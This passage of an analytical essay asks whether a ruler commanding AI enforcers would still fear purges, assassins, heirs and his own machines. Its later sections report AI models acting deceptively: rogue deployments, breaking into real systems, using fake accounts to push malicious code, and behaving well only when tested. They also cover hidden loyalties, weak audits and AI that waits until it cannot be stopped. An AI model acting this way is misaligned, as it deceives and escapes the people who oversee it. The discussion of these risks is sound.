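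Sudduth says Xi's motive is unclear, but points out that dictators also purge as a precaution. A loyal man who stays in a key post for years can gather followers and become a rival without having planned to. On this reading, even a leader as dominant as Xi saw danger in leaving a respected general in his post. But Zhang held real military power, so his removal doesn't show that Xi would have feared him if machines had commanded the troops.

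A ruler with AI enforcers would have more reason to worry about his technical staff. A newly appointed engineer knows little about the system, but in five years he may know it better than anyone. Sudduth's dictators purge people at that early stage, while they are weak but expected to become stronger. Baturo and Olar found it safer for rulers to move people between posts, but that would be difficult if only a handful of engineers understood the system.

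Automation would also make purges less risky for the ruler. Goldring and Matthews (2023) argue in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that purging people who command force weakens a dictator against outside enemies. Saddam Hussein, for example, eased off his purges and began promoting officers on merit when he realised that losing the war with Iran could drive him from power. AI enforcers would remove much of this risk, along with the guardianship dilemma that produces it. A suspicious ruler could then dismiss a general on a whim without weakening his defences.

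Lieutenants who could no longer threaten the ruler would also lose their bargaining position. In Sudduth's model, the dictator offers them exactly the share of resources they could expect to gain from a coup, so if a coup has no chance, he offers them nothing. A ruler who no longer feared his ministers might keep them out of affection or habit, or he might retire them because he had no use for them. Most likely, the ruler would purge far fewer ministers and generals out of fear, but would become more suspicious of engineers and members of his household.

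### From coups to assassins

The insiders who remained dangerous would probably use different methods. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (2022), by John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright, studies autocracies between 1946 and 2010. According to PoliSciData's short summary of the paper, *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, when a leader had little personal control, elites replaced him through a coup and kept the regime. When he had more, they turned to coups that overthrew the whole regime. When he had the most, coups became too risky and they relied increasingly on assassination.

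Rule through AI enforcers would be about as personal as rule can get, so the same shift seems likely. Like a poisoner, an engineer who secretly altered the machines could act alone, so the ruler would get little warning of either.

The finding is about which methods plotters choose, so the total danger could still fall a great deal. Some insiders who would join a coup wouldn't commit murder, especially if they expected to die for it. But rulers often survive coups, in exile or prison, so a ruler who faced assassins instead might be attacked less often and still fear each attack more.

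Surviving an assassination attempt might not help a ruler much either. Timoneda and colleagues found a surge in rulers' personal power after failed coups but none after failed assassination attempts. They explain that a coup, unlike an assassination attempt, forces officers to choose sides in public, which shows the survivor whom to remove and whom to keep.

A ruler's appeal as a target depends partly on what would happen after his death. *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015), from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, found that heads of state were most vulnerable in authoritarian regimes where the leader had great power but there were no settled rules for succession. A ruler whose machines obey him alone has as much power as any leader in that study, and unless he has settled whom they will obey next, an assassin has reason to hope that killing him would bring sweeping change.

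## Would succession still threaten the ruler?

If a ruler decides whom his machines will obey after he dies, that person gains from his death. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. The heir has a motive to hasten the ruler's death, and his position brings him allies and resources that would help him do it. Queen Elizabeth I of England refused to name a successor for this reason. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), she told the Scottish ambassador that her people were fickle, always unhappy with their current ruler and looking to the next in line.

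Refusing to name an heir is dangerous too. A ruler's supporters stay loyal partly because they expect him to keep rewarding them, and that becomes less certain as he ages. If nobody knows who comes next, they face a struggle in which the losers may go to prison or die. Some will start preparing for it while he is still alive, and one may decide to seize power first.

In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that letting the eldest son inherit eases both problems. Everyone knows who is next. A son can also wait to inherit because he is usually young enough to outlive his father, whereas a brother of about the ruler's age may well die first.

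### How rulers with and without heirs fared

In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if his own subjects murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
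| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell also compared states with themselves before and after they changed their succession rules, in case only kings who were already strong could insist on their sons inheriting. The risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower when the eldest son inherited than when the elite elected the monarch. They also found that monarchs succeeded by a brother were at least four times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by a son. Part of that gap may exist because men who overthrow a king and take his throne are seldom his sons.

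Succession by brothers protected rulers less well than election did, though not in every version of the analysis. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with an heir about his own age.

The evidence on modern dictators is less clear. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They think ambitious insiders who are in line for power have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. But Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, estimated the risk of a coup in 103 countries and found that dictatorships were less likely to have a vice president when that risk was high. If mostly secure rulers name heirs, their existing security may explain why they face fewer coup attempts. Frantz and Stein used a statistical method meant to address this kind of problem, so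 the disagreement remains open.

Naming an heir also tells everybody else that they will not inherit. Sharman gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years and fell in 2017 after making clear that his wife would succeed him. Her rivals had no way to power except a coup. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, an undergraduate thesis (Lee, 2026), builds a formal model around rivals who are passed over and concludes that naming an heir usually makes a ruler less safe. Dictators seem to agree, since by Lee's count dictatorships had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023.

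A weak heir is less dangerous to the ruler but may not be able to take over. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African dictatorships whose constitutions make the vice president the successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. A vice president has resources of his own, which deter others from challenging him. Naming a successor without a power base did not have the same effect. But the resources that help an heir take over peacefully also make it easier for him to take over before the ruler is ready to leave.

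When a dictator dies in office of natural causes, the regime usually survives. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Coups occurred in the year of the leader's death in 6% of cases, compared with 32% for other exits. In a summary for Good Authority, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the insiders who had gone along with the old ruler want to keep their privileges, so they unite behind a new leader. Highly personalist regimes collapsed more often than those with strong institutions, but still only 22% of the time.

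Medieval elites had more reason to worry. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo, 2020) quotes a later study by Kokkonen and Sundell, which found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war. The modern figures suggest that a dictator's supporters might do better to wait for him to die than to overthrow him. But those figures cover only rulers who died in office, so they leave out any whose supporters panicked about the succession and overthrew them. They are therefore better evidence about what follows a dictator's death than about how safe he was without an heir.

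### Rivals by birth

In a ruling family, a relative can be a rival even if no one has named him heir. For two centuries the Ottoman Empire had no formal rule of succession. Sharman describes how the sultan's sons governed different provinces and raced to the capital when their father died. Whoever won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others were murdered.

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon after. He was Kim Jong Un's elder half-brother and had once seemed the likely heir to North Korea, but he had lived abroad for years and had no troops or office. The women said they thought they were filming a prank. The United States and South Korea blamed the North Korean government, which denied it. South Korea's intelligence service told legislators that Kim Jong Un had issued a standing order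 to kill his half-brother when he came to power.

If that is right, Kim Jong Un still wanted Kim Jong Nam dead after five years in power, although he had already executed his powerful uncle and Kim Jong Nam could hardly have organised a coup from Macau. The motive isn't known. It may have been anger, since Kim Jong Nam had criticised the family's rule to a Japanese journalist, but he could also have been an obvious candidate for a foreign government that wanted to replace his brother. AI enforcers that guaranteed a ruler's power in only one country wouldn't remove this danger, because they couldn't stop another state from sheltering a claimant, whereas a worldwide guarantee would leave no other state to do so.

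### When the heir inherits the machines

It takes time to transfer the loyalty of human followers to an heir. Hafez al-Assad spent six years building support for his son Bashar in Syria. An heir needs this support because generals and ministers might otherwise refuse to obey him, but the support also gives him the means to rebel while the old ruler is alive.

AI enforcers could make these years unnecessary. The ruler could instruct them to obey his daughter from the moment he dies. She would need no soldiers or supporters before then, and nobody could challenge her afterwards. That would give her the power base Meng says an heir needs and remove much of Herz's worry.

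The machines would need a reliable way to confirm that the ruler was dead, because an heir who could fool them would take command while he was still alive. The ruler could demand overwhelming proof, but then the machines might have no commander for days after a real death. Illness is a harder problem. A ruler in a coma can't give orders, and one with dementia may give terrible ones, so he needs a rule for when command should pass to somebody else. Anyone who could get the machines to apply that rule too early could depose him without a fight.

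The heir could also kill the ruler. An Ottoman prince who murdered the sultan would still have had to win over the army, whereas machines instructed to obey the heir when the ruler dies would do so immediately. AI surveillance might make murder much harder, but an heir who managed it would be more certain to take power. Many countries bar killers from inheriting from their victims, and the ruler could adopt the same rule. This would deter an obvious murder, but perhaps not a poisoning that looked like a stroke.

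A ruler could also keep his heir's name secret. In eighteenth-century China, the Yongzheng emperor wrote down his choice and had it sealed in a box behind a plaque in the palace, to be opened after his death. A ruler with AI could store the name in his machines. His supporters would know that somebody would take over, and no son could be sure of gaining from his death. But each son might still think he was the likely choice. A ruler who wanted his heir to govern well would also have to let him practise, which would reveal the choice. If the heir practised commanding the enforcers, he could refuse to give up control of them, and he would be as dangerous as any lieutenant with access to the system.

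The ruler may also gain less from having an heir than past rulers did. Konrad and Mui (2017) point out in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* that an heir can protect the ruler against other challengers. A ruler with loyal machines hardly needs that protection, so his main reasons for naming an heir would be love of his family, concern for what comes after him and the need for a deputy.

### Whether the heir should wait

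An heir may rebel out of fear as well as greed. In the formal model in *Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021), the ruler fears that the heir will overthrow her, and the heir fears that she will drop him. He may therefore rebel before he is strong enough to have a good chance. The heir's fear has some basis. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in Chinese history who lost their titles, 21 of whom were executed by the ruler who demoted them or by the next one.

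An heir should plot against the ruler only if the plot is more likely to put him in power than waiting is. Suppose that in any year the ruler dies with probability *d* and drops the heir with probability *r*, and that otherwise the heir's position stays the same. His chance *W* of inheriting by waiting is then *W* = *d* + (1 − *d* − *r*)*W*, which gives *W* = *d*/(*d* + *r*).

If *d* and *r* are both 5%, the threshold is 50%. An American man in his late seventies has roughly a 5% yearly risk of death. If life extension cut the ruler's risk to 0.1%, about that of a young adult, the threshold would fall to 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. A plot with a 10% chance of success would then be a good gamble for the heir, though it would have been a bad one when the ruler's risk of death was 5%.

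This assumes that the throne is worth the same however the heir gets it, that he doesn't mind waiting, and that he ends up with nothing if the ruler drops him or a plot fails. It also assumes that the yearly chances stay the same and that the heir doesn't die first. The next table shows how much the threshold changes if he is impatient, or if a dropped heir gets a comfortable life worth half as much to him as the throne.

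| Ruler's yearly chance of dying | Heir's yearly chance of being dropped | Threshold, basic case | If the heir discounts the future at 5% a year | If a dropped heir keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 2% | 75% |

The ruler could therefore do a lot to keep his heir patient. He could promise never to drop him, but this doesn't work on an heir who is unwilling to wait for centuries. A generous pension for dropped heirs works better, because an heir with a good life to fall back on has something to lose from a failed plot. But the heir would have to believe that he would get the pension, and the fate of the Chinese princes suggests that he shouldn't. The ruler could program the machines to keep the promise, as he could with his lieutenants' jobs, but then they would no longer obey only him.

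A low threshold also doesn't mean that the heir will strike. If the machines are loyal to the ruler and the heir has no access to them, his chance of success may be 0.1%, and he should wait even if the threshold is 2%. An heir who has practised commanding the machines could have a far better chance. So life extension makes training an heir much more dangerous, but adds little danger from an heir who can't reach the ruler or his machines.

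Zhou's model supports the same conclusion. When the ruler reigns for a long time, conflict between ruler and heir is unlikely at the beginning, because the heir is weak, and at the end, because the dying ruler would rather have a strong heir than none. It is most likely in the middle, when the heir has grown powerful and the ruler is still healthy. Zhou assumes that the ruler's health gets steadily worse. If it didn't, the two might stay in the middle stage for as long as the ruler lived.

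### Doing without an heir

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that life extension could solve the succession problem. In his essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he previewed on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. New leaders moderated these regimes, so a dictator who didn't die could prevent such changes. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more.

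His concern is how long a regime lasts, but life extension would also affect the ruler's own safety. Supporters who expected the ruler to live for centuries would have little reason to worry about who came next. The ruler could still die by accident or murder, though, and would have more years to lose. An 80-year-old who is murdered loses perhaps eight years, whereas somebody with a yearly death risk of 0.1% loses about a thousand on average. Some rulers might grow more cautious, although people don't necessarily fear death in proportion to the years they would lose.

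A simpler solution is to have no successor. Leon Taylor concludes in a preliminary economics paper that a purely self-interested ruler will not name one. Kokkonen and Sundell's results give this some support, since they found an heir of the wrong age more dangerous than no clear heir. AI enforcers also weaken the main objection to this, because anxious supporters can't stage a coup without troops. Under partial automation they still can, and the political scientist Myron Rush argued in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the coming succession crisis affects a dictatorship long before the dictator dies.

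The machines would still have to do something when the ruler died. If they obeyed whoever reached the controls first, his relatives and engineers would be in the same position as the Ottoman princes. They would want to know where the controls were and who else wanted them, and the ruler would find it hard to tell this from a plot against him. A ruler without an heir would also have nobody to act for him if he fell ill. He might well appoint a deputy, who would have many of the same temptations as an heir.

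The third proposal is for the AI to carry on by itself after the ruler's death. Stephen Clare, in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a dictator could give an AI system full control of the armed forces, surveillance and cyber defences, and tell it to keep pursuing his goals. Digital error correction, which detects and repairs damaged data, could keep those goals from changing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions built on advanced AI could preserve and competently pursue a detailed set of values for millions of years or longer. Clare thinks it unlikely that anyone will manage this but doesn't rule it out.

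Leaving command to an AI would appeal to a ruler because no human would gain power when he died. His children would have less reason to poison him, and an assassin who hoped for political change would get the same policies from the AI. A perfectly faithful AI would have nothing to gain from his death either, since it would already be carrying out his wishes. But an AI whose aims differed even slightly from his could gain from his death, so the plan depends on the AI staying faithful.

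Choosing an AI as successor would also shut out everyone who had hoped to inherit power, including the ruler's own children, whereas Mugabe's choice of his wife shut out a rival faction. They would know their only chance was to act before he died. Under either guarantee, most of them could do nothing. Under partial automation, though, announcing the plan could provoke the coup it was supposed to make pointless, so a prudent ruler would keep it secret until the enforcers no longer needed human help.

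He would also have to decide how much the AI could reinterpret his wishes. Strict instructions might go badly wrong in circumstances he hadn't foreseen, but if the AI could revise them, he would be less sure that his regime would stay as he wanted it. This would matter only to a ruler who cares what happens after his death.

### A ruler who cares only about his own lifetime

In Zhou's model, the ruler gets a reward if her heir takes over peacefully, and its size depends on how much she cares about the regime's future. If she doesn't care at all, an heir brings her only the risk of being overthrown. This seems to imply that a selfish ruler can ignore the succession.

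A ruler who relies on human enforcers can't ignore succession, because his supporters care about their own futures and can act on their fears while he is alive. A ruler whose power was guaranteed worldwide by AI could refuse to discuss it, and his frightened ministers would have to accept that. He would still have to consider who gains from his death, since somebody near him might be able to kill him. If control of the machines passes to his son, the son gains. If they shut down, everyone who wants to be free of him gains, possibly including people close to him. People would have the least to gain from his death if the AI kept enforcing his orders afterward, so even a ruler with no interest in the future might choose that for his own protection. His subjects could then live under his orders for centuries.

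He could also use the machines to punish people for his death. The historian Josephus reports that the dying Herod the Great, king of Judea, had prominent men locked in a stadium and ordered them executed at his death so that the country would mourn. His sister let them go, but machines would obey such an order. A ruler could threaten to have his whole household killed if any of them murdered him. This would give each of them a strong reason to protect him from the others, but it would also give them all a reason to run away or to help anyone who offered to disable the machines before he died.

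## Could a ruler trust the AI itself?

A ruler who had dealt with his lieutenants and his heir would still depend on his AI enforcers. He could fear that their aims differed from his own, that they secretly served somebody else, or that somebody had stolen or altered a system that was loyal when he received it. He would need a different kind of check for each.

### What could go wrong with the machines

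Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but different aims can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later. Researchers call a system "misaligned" if its aims are not the ones its developers intended. Suppose engineers train AI enforcers to keep the regime stable, which for years means protecting the ruler. If he becomes senile and orders them to shell his own ministries, a system that aims at stability might lock him in his bedroom. A system that aims only to keep him alive might never let him out of the bunker. Either could happen without anyone conspiring against him.

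Misaligned aims are already a practical concern. In early 2026, METR, a group that tests advanced AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing.

A secret loyalty, by contrast, has to be planted by someone, so the ruler can at least draw up a list of suspects, such as his son, his chief engineer or the foreign state that sold him the system.

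Theft and alteration are the threats closest to ordinary computer security. Engineers can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the AI's file. If the cryptography holds and whoever compares the codes is honest, the ruler can confirm that his drones run the system his engineers approved. But that system may have been disloyal from the start. The fingerprint also doesn't reveal theft, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. A rival with a copy could study it in private for weaknesses.

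It can be hard to tell these failures apart even afterwards. In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one critic complained the company had told Congress the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", in a letter it later walked back. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A ruler whose drone fired on his own convoy would also have to work out whether to blame the setup or the AI, and he would have to consider sabotage as well.

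The dangers from the AI itself matter more as the ruler's other dangers shrink. If his military were only partly automated, human soldiers could still shoot down malfunctioning drones, but no army or foreign government would be left to rescue him if AI guaranteed his power worldwide.

### Harari's argument that dictators are easy to manipulate

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) and in the WIRED article *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms* that dictators are especially exposed to AI. An AI that manipulated the American president would still face Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it would have to manipulate only one person, for example by flattery or false alarms, and that person has usually silenced everyone who could overrule him. *Nexus* calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" and gives the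 Roman emperor Tiberius as an example of the kind of ruler an AI might win over.

Tiberius spent his last years on Capri, while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what reached him from Rome. According to Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia wrote to him about Sejanus's plot and sent the letter with a slave she trusted, and Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. If an AI had been screening the emperor's visitors and post, as it might well do for a ruler who feared assassins, the letter might never have arrived.

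Harari's argument depends on the ruler relying on the AI for information or advice. Harari says the one missing ingredient is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. A ruler could use AI to clear the streets and guard the gates but get his news and advice from people. He would be harder for the AI to manipulate, but he would have to trust those people, and he would lose much of the surveillance that was supposed to protect him from them. He would also still depend on the AI enforcers' reports of what they had seen and done.

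*Nexus* also covers a danger that even a ruler who isn't gullible would face. As Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* summarises it, a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible would sometimes be strong enough to act against the autocrat himself. The ruler would then face the same guardianship dilemma with software as with an army.

### Guards that nobody can punish

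In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. AI agents can move across borders and hide from any one country's police. The police can't threaten them either, because software has no body to imprison and doesn't respond to the reasons that move people. AI agents can only simulate loyalty to a party or a nation, so the regime can't rely on it. Veitch adds that authoritarian governments often justify themselves by delivering growth. If AI delivers that growth by making workers redundant, the regime will face more disaffected citizens as well as machines it can't control.

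Whether the drones' loyalty is simulated should matter little to a ruler. The sentries Hiero envied did their duty out of fear for themselves. A ruler needs drones that behave loyally in every situation that arises, whether or not they feel anything.

The point about punishment is more serious. An officer who despises the ruler may still obey him for fear of prison, so a ruler with human guards can rely on fear when loyalty fails. With AI enforcers, almost everything depends on the training having worked. On the other hand, engineers can run a copy of an AI through thousands of invented situations, inspect its internal workings and retrain it if they don't like what they find, none of which secret police can do to a colonel.

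Many of the agents Veitch has in mind, such as foreign hacking systems, are outside the regime's control. Loyal enforcers might be a ruler's best defence against those. So this part of his argument is mainly a reason to expect more attacks from outside, and it has little bearing on whether a ruler could trust his own machines.

### What inspectors can find today

Tests do sometimes stop a bad system. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short on safety. OpenAI had been expected to launch it in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised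 tasks. A ruler could likewise reject a new generation of enforcers and keep the old one, although this might be hard if a rival was pulling ahead.

If an AI passed a test, a ruler still might not know whether to trust it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Improved training would give a ruler a better guard, but a model that recognised the test might behave well only when inspected.

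The most detailed public attempt to show that a company's own AI is safe is probably Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This would not reassure a ruler, because AI enforcers would have to be very capable to guarantee his power.

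*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of Anthropic's claims treat the absence of evidence of misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. This reasoning works only if models are unlikely to misbehave in secret.

Passing an inspection should reassure a ruler only if disloyal enforcers are more likely to fail it than loyal ones. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that his enforcers are disloyal, and that loyal enforcers always pass. If disloyal ones would fail half the time, one pass should cut his estimate to about 5%. If disloyal ones would always pass too, his estimate should stay at 10% however many inspections he orders.

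For planted loyalties, some current methods are close to the second case. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty tried five ways of drawing it out by questioning, and none ever worked. Telling them what circumstances set it off didn't help, but telling them which politician the model served helped somewhat. Asking outright then exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts, but in 3% or fewer when the examples used to plant it made up an eighth or less of the training data.

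A ruler's suspicions might therefore help his engineers find a hidden loyalty in the system. They could test it for loyalty to his brother, then to each of his generals, and might eventually try the right name. But if they pressed hard enough, a system with no hidden loyalty might also appear to have one. When an automated auditor knew both the name and the circumstances, the smallest model with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

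Checking how a system was made worked better than questioning it. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI read samples of the training data, it found planted examples even when they were rare, though less precisely as they became rarer. They also describe an earlier exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Tools for looking inside the model could recover the objective, but direct questioning failed.

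These experiments used small models, and the loyalty Lamerton and Roger planted was narrow. A more capable system might hide a loyalty better, while a broader loyalty might be easier to notice. Both successful methods also require access to the system's internal workings or its training data. A ruler whose own engineers built his enforcers could insist on that access, but a ruler who bought them from a great power probably couldn't.

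### Who checks the checker

Few rulers could do any of this work themselves. A ruler would need experts, who could lie about the result or sabotage the system while examining it, and who might be the engineers he already had reason to fear. He could instead use a second AI to examine the first, but he would need some reason to trust the second AI, and a third AI brought in to check it would raise the same question.

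AI companies already have this problem, because their systems produce far more records than people can read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins like the four it had already found. Spending one second on each would take a person about 15 years without sleep. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad. Anyone who relies on this result is therefore relying partly on Claude to report Claude's misconduct. Anthropic's August report also included Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

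Computer scientists faced a version of this problem before modern AI. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described how a compiler, the program that turns readable code into something a computer can run, could put a hidden flaw into other programs and into new copies of itself. Nobody would find the flaw by reading the source code. David Wheeler later showed how to detect it by rebuilding the compiler with a second, independent one and checking that the results matched exactly. Doing the same for an AI system would mean repeating its whole training from the records and comparing the two systems. That would be very expensive, and somebody would still have to vouch for the records.

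A chain of checks can end at something simple enough for a person to trust. Mathematicians already rely on this when a complicated program finds a proof too long for anyone to read, because a short, well-studied program can check each step. If engineers could prove that an AI system was loyal, a ruler might only have to trust the short program. But someone would first have to define loyalty precisely enough to prove anything about it, and the definition would have to cover cases like the senile ruler who orders an attack on his own ministries. At present, AI systems that check other AI systems are about as complicated as the ones they check, so each added check creates about as much to worry about as it removes.

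### Why a ruler's secrecy makes this worse

Outside inspectors help partly because preparing for them makes people recheck their own work. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. The company noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and then found the fourth incident. A ruler without outside inspectors might never have discovered it.

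But inspectors need to see things that the owner would rather hide. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's public risk report left out some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

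A ruler would have far more to hide than a company worried about competitors. An inspector who learns how the enforcers fail also learns how to overthrow him. A foreign inspector might tell his government. An inspector chosen from the ruler's subjects becomes one more insider with dangerous knowledge, and he may be too frightened to report a serious fault that the ruler's favourite engineer had missed. The ruler could also hardly invite the world's researchers to attack his system and publish what they found.

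Secrecy protects a ruler by making it harder for enemies to exploit faults in his AI enforcers. But it also prevents the people who might have reassured him from finding out whether the system is safe.

### What governments say about human control

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

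A leader who was privately afraid of his own AI might choose such words, but so might one who wanted to look responsible, reassure smaller countries or slow down a rival. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans are to have control. A robot army that obeyed Xi alone would be under human control, even though it is what people worried about AI-enabled coups have in mind.

Governments' actions are better evidence than their announcements. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Compliance is costly for Chinese companies, so the leadership presumably cares about the requirement. But it is mainly evidence that leaders worry about what AI tells citizens, not about what AI might do to them as leaders.

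A leader who feared the machines themselves would probably keep human officers in command of them, even when this slowed his forces and no foreign government was watching. Outsiders would find this hard to observe. Even if they saw it, they couldn't be sure he feared the machines. He might have kept the officers because he thought they made fewer mistakes, or because he didn't dare dismiss them.

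### What could reassure a ruler

Methods for detecting hidden aims may improve a great deal. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, so researchers have had little time to find better ways of exposing such loyalties.

A ruler could also have several AI systems check one another. Suppose each of two inspectors misses a disloyal system 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If the same team built both from the same data, they may well miss the same things, and the figure could stay close to 10%. A ruler might therefore buy inspectors from rival powers that were unlikely to conspire. Unlike splitting up an army, this wouldn't weaken the force that protects him. But each supplier would learn about the ruler's defences, and very capable systems might learn to cooperate without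 instruction from their makers.

A long record of good service is also evidence of loyalty. Suppose the ruler starts with a 10% suspicion, and disloyal enforcers would have a 20% chance of giving themselves away each year. They would have about an 11% chance of going ten years without doing so, so after ten quiet years his suspicion should fall to about 1%. A ruler who isn't anxious by nature might stop thinking about it well before then.

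But a good track record is reassuring only if a disloyal system would reveal itself at an ordinary moment. A system waiting until nobody could stop it would behave perfectly while human troops remained, so ten good years under partial automation would be no evidence of how it would behave under a worldwide guarantee. Tiberius relied on his guard commander, Sejanus, for about 17 years before having him killed.

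Engineers might eventually remove some of this fear. Theft, alteration and secret loyalty are mostly problems that better techniques could solve. Somebody has to plant a secret loyalty, and may leave traces that an honest inspector with full access can find. The hardest case is a system with aims of its own. The ruler most needs to know what his enforcers would do if they could get rid of him and nobody could stop them, but he can't safely test that. His engineers can only simulate the situation, and a capable system may recognize the simulation. Better tools for reading a system's aims directly might solve this too, though nobody knows yet whether they would work on systems more capable than the people using them.

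A ruler will never be certain that an AI can be trusted, but rulers can't be certain about their bodyguards or wives either, and many have trusted them anyway. A ruler needs good reason to think that the danger is very small, and nothing known today rules that out in principle.

Even with better ways to check the AI, a ruler would have to take somebody's word that he could trust it, unless the final check was simple enough for him to do himself. In a country with independent inspectors, courts and newspapers, a leader can compare what he hears from people who have different interests and are free to contradict one another. A ruler who has made the AI obey him alone will probably have got rid of most of those people, and he may not believe the ones who are left.

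## Would better information end a ruler's suspicion?

Frightened people tell a ruler what he wants to hear, so he can't know which of them are loyal. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests regularly sent him all the lyre prizes. When their envoys begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, Nero announced that only the Greeks really listened to music. A less vain man would have realised that he could learn nothing from their applause, because they would have clapped however badly he performed.

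Wintrobe thought that rulers have trouble judging loyalty, because the harsher their threats, the more carefully people hide what they think. More power therefore gives a ruler more reason to be afraid. AI surveillance might solve this dictator's dilemma, because a ruler could judge people by where they go and whom they talk to in private, without asking them anything.

### Ruling without knowing

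A ruler may not need to know what people think if he can easily crush any opposition. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a formal model. Neither the ruler nor his opponents know whether he is popular, but both can see whether crowds cheer him. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression because more people fake their support. If the chance that he is popular is *p* before the cheering, it is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) afterwards.

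He can then call out his security forces, which is costly but always keeps him in power. Or he can do nothing, in which case he loses power if he is unpopular and his opponents challenge him. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the ruler starts with a 40% chance of being popular, and his opponents challenge him if they think there is more than a 20% chance that he is unpopular.

| Regime | Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that he is popular if they cheer | Cost of calling out the forces, as a share of what power is worth to him | What happens after cheering |
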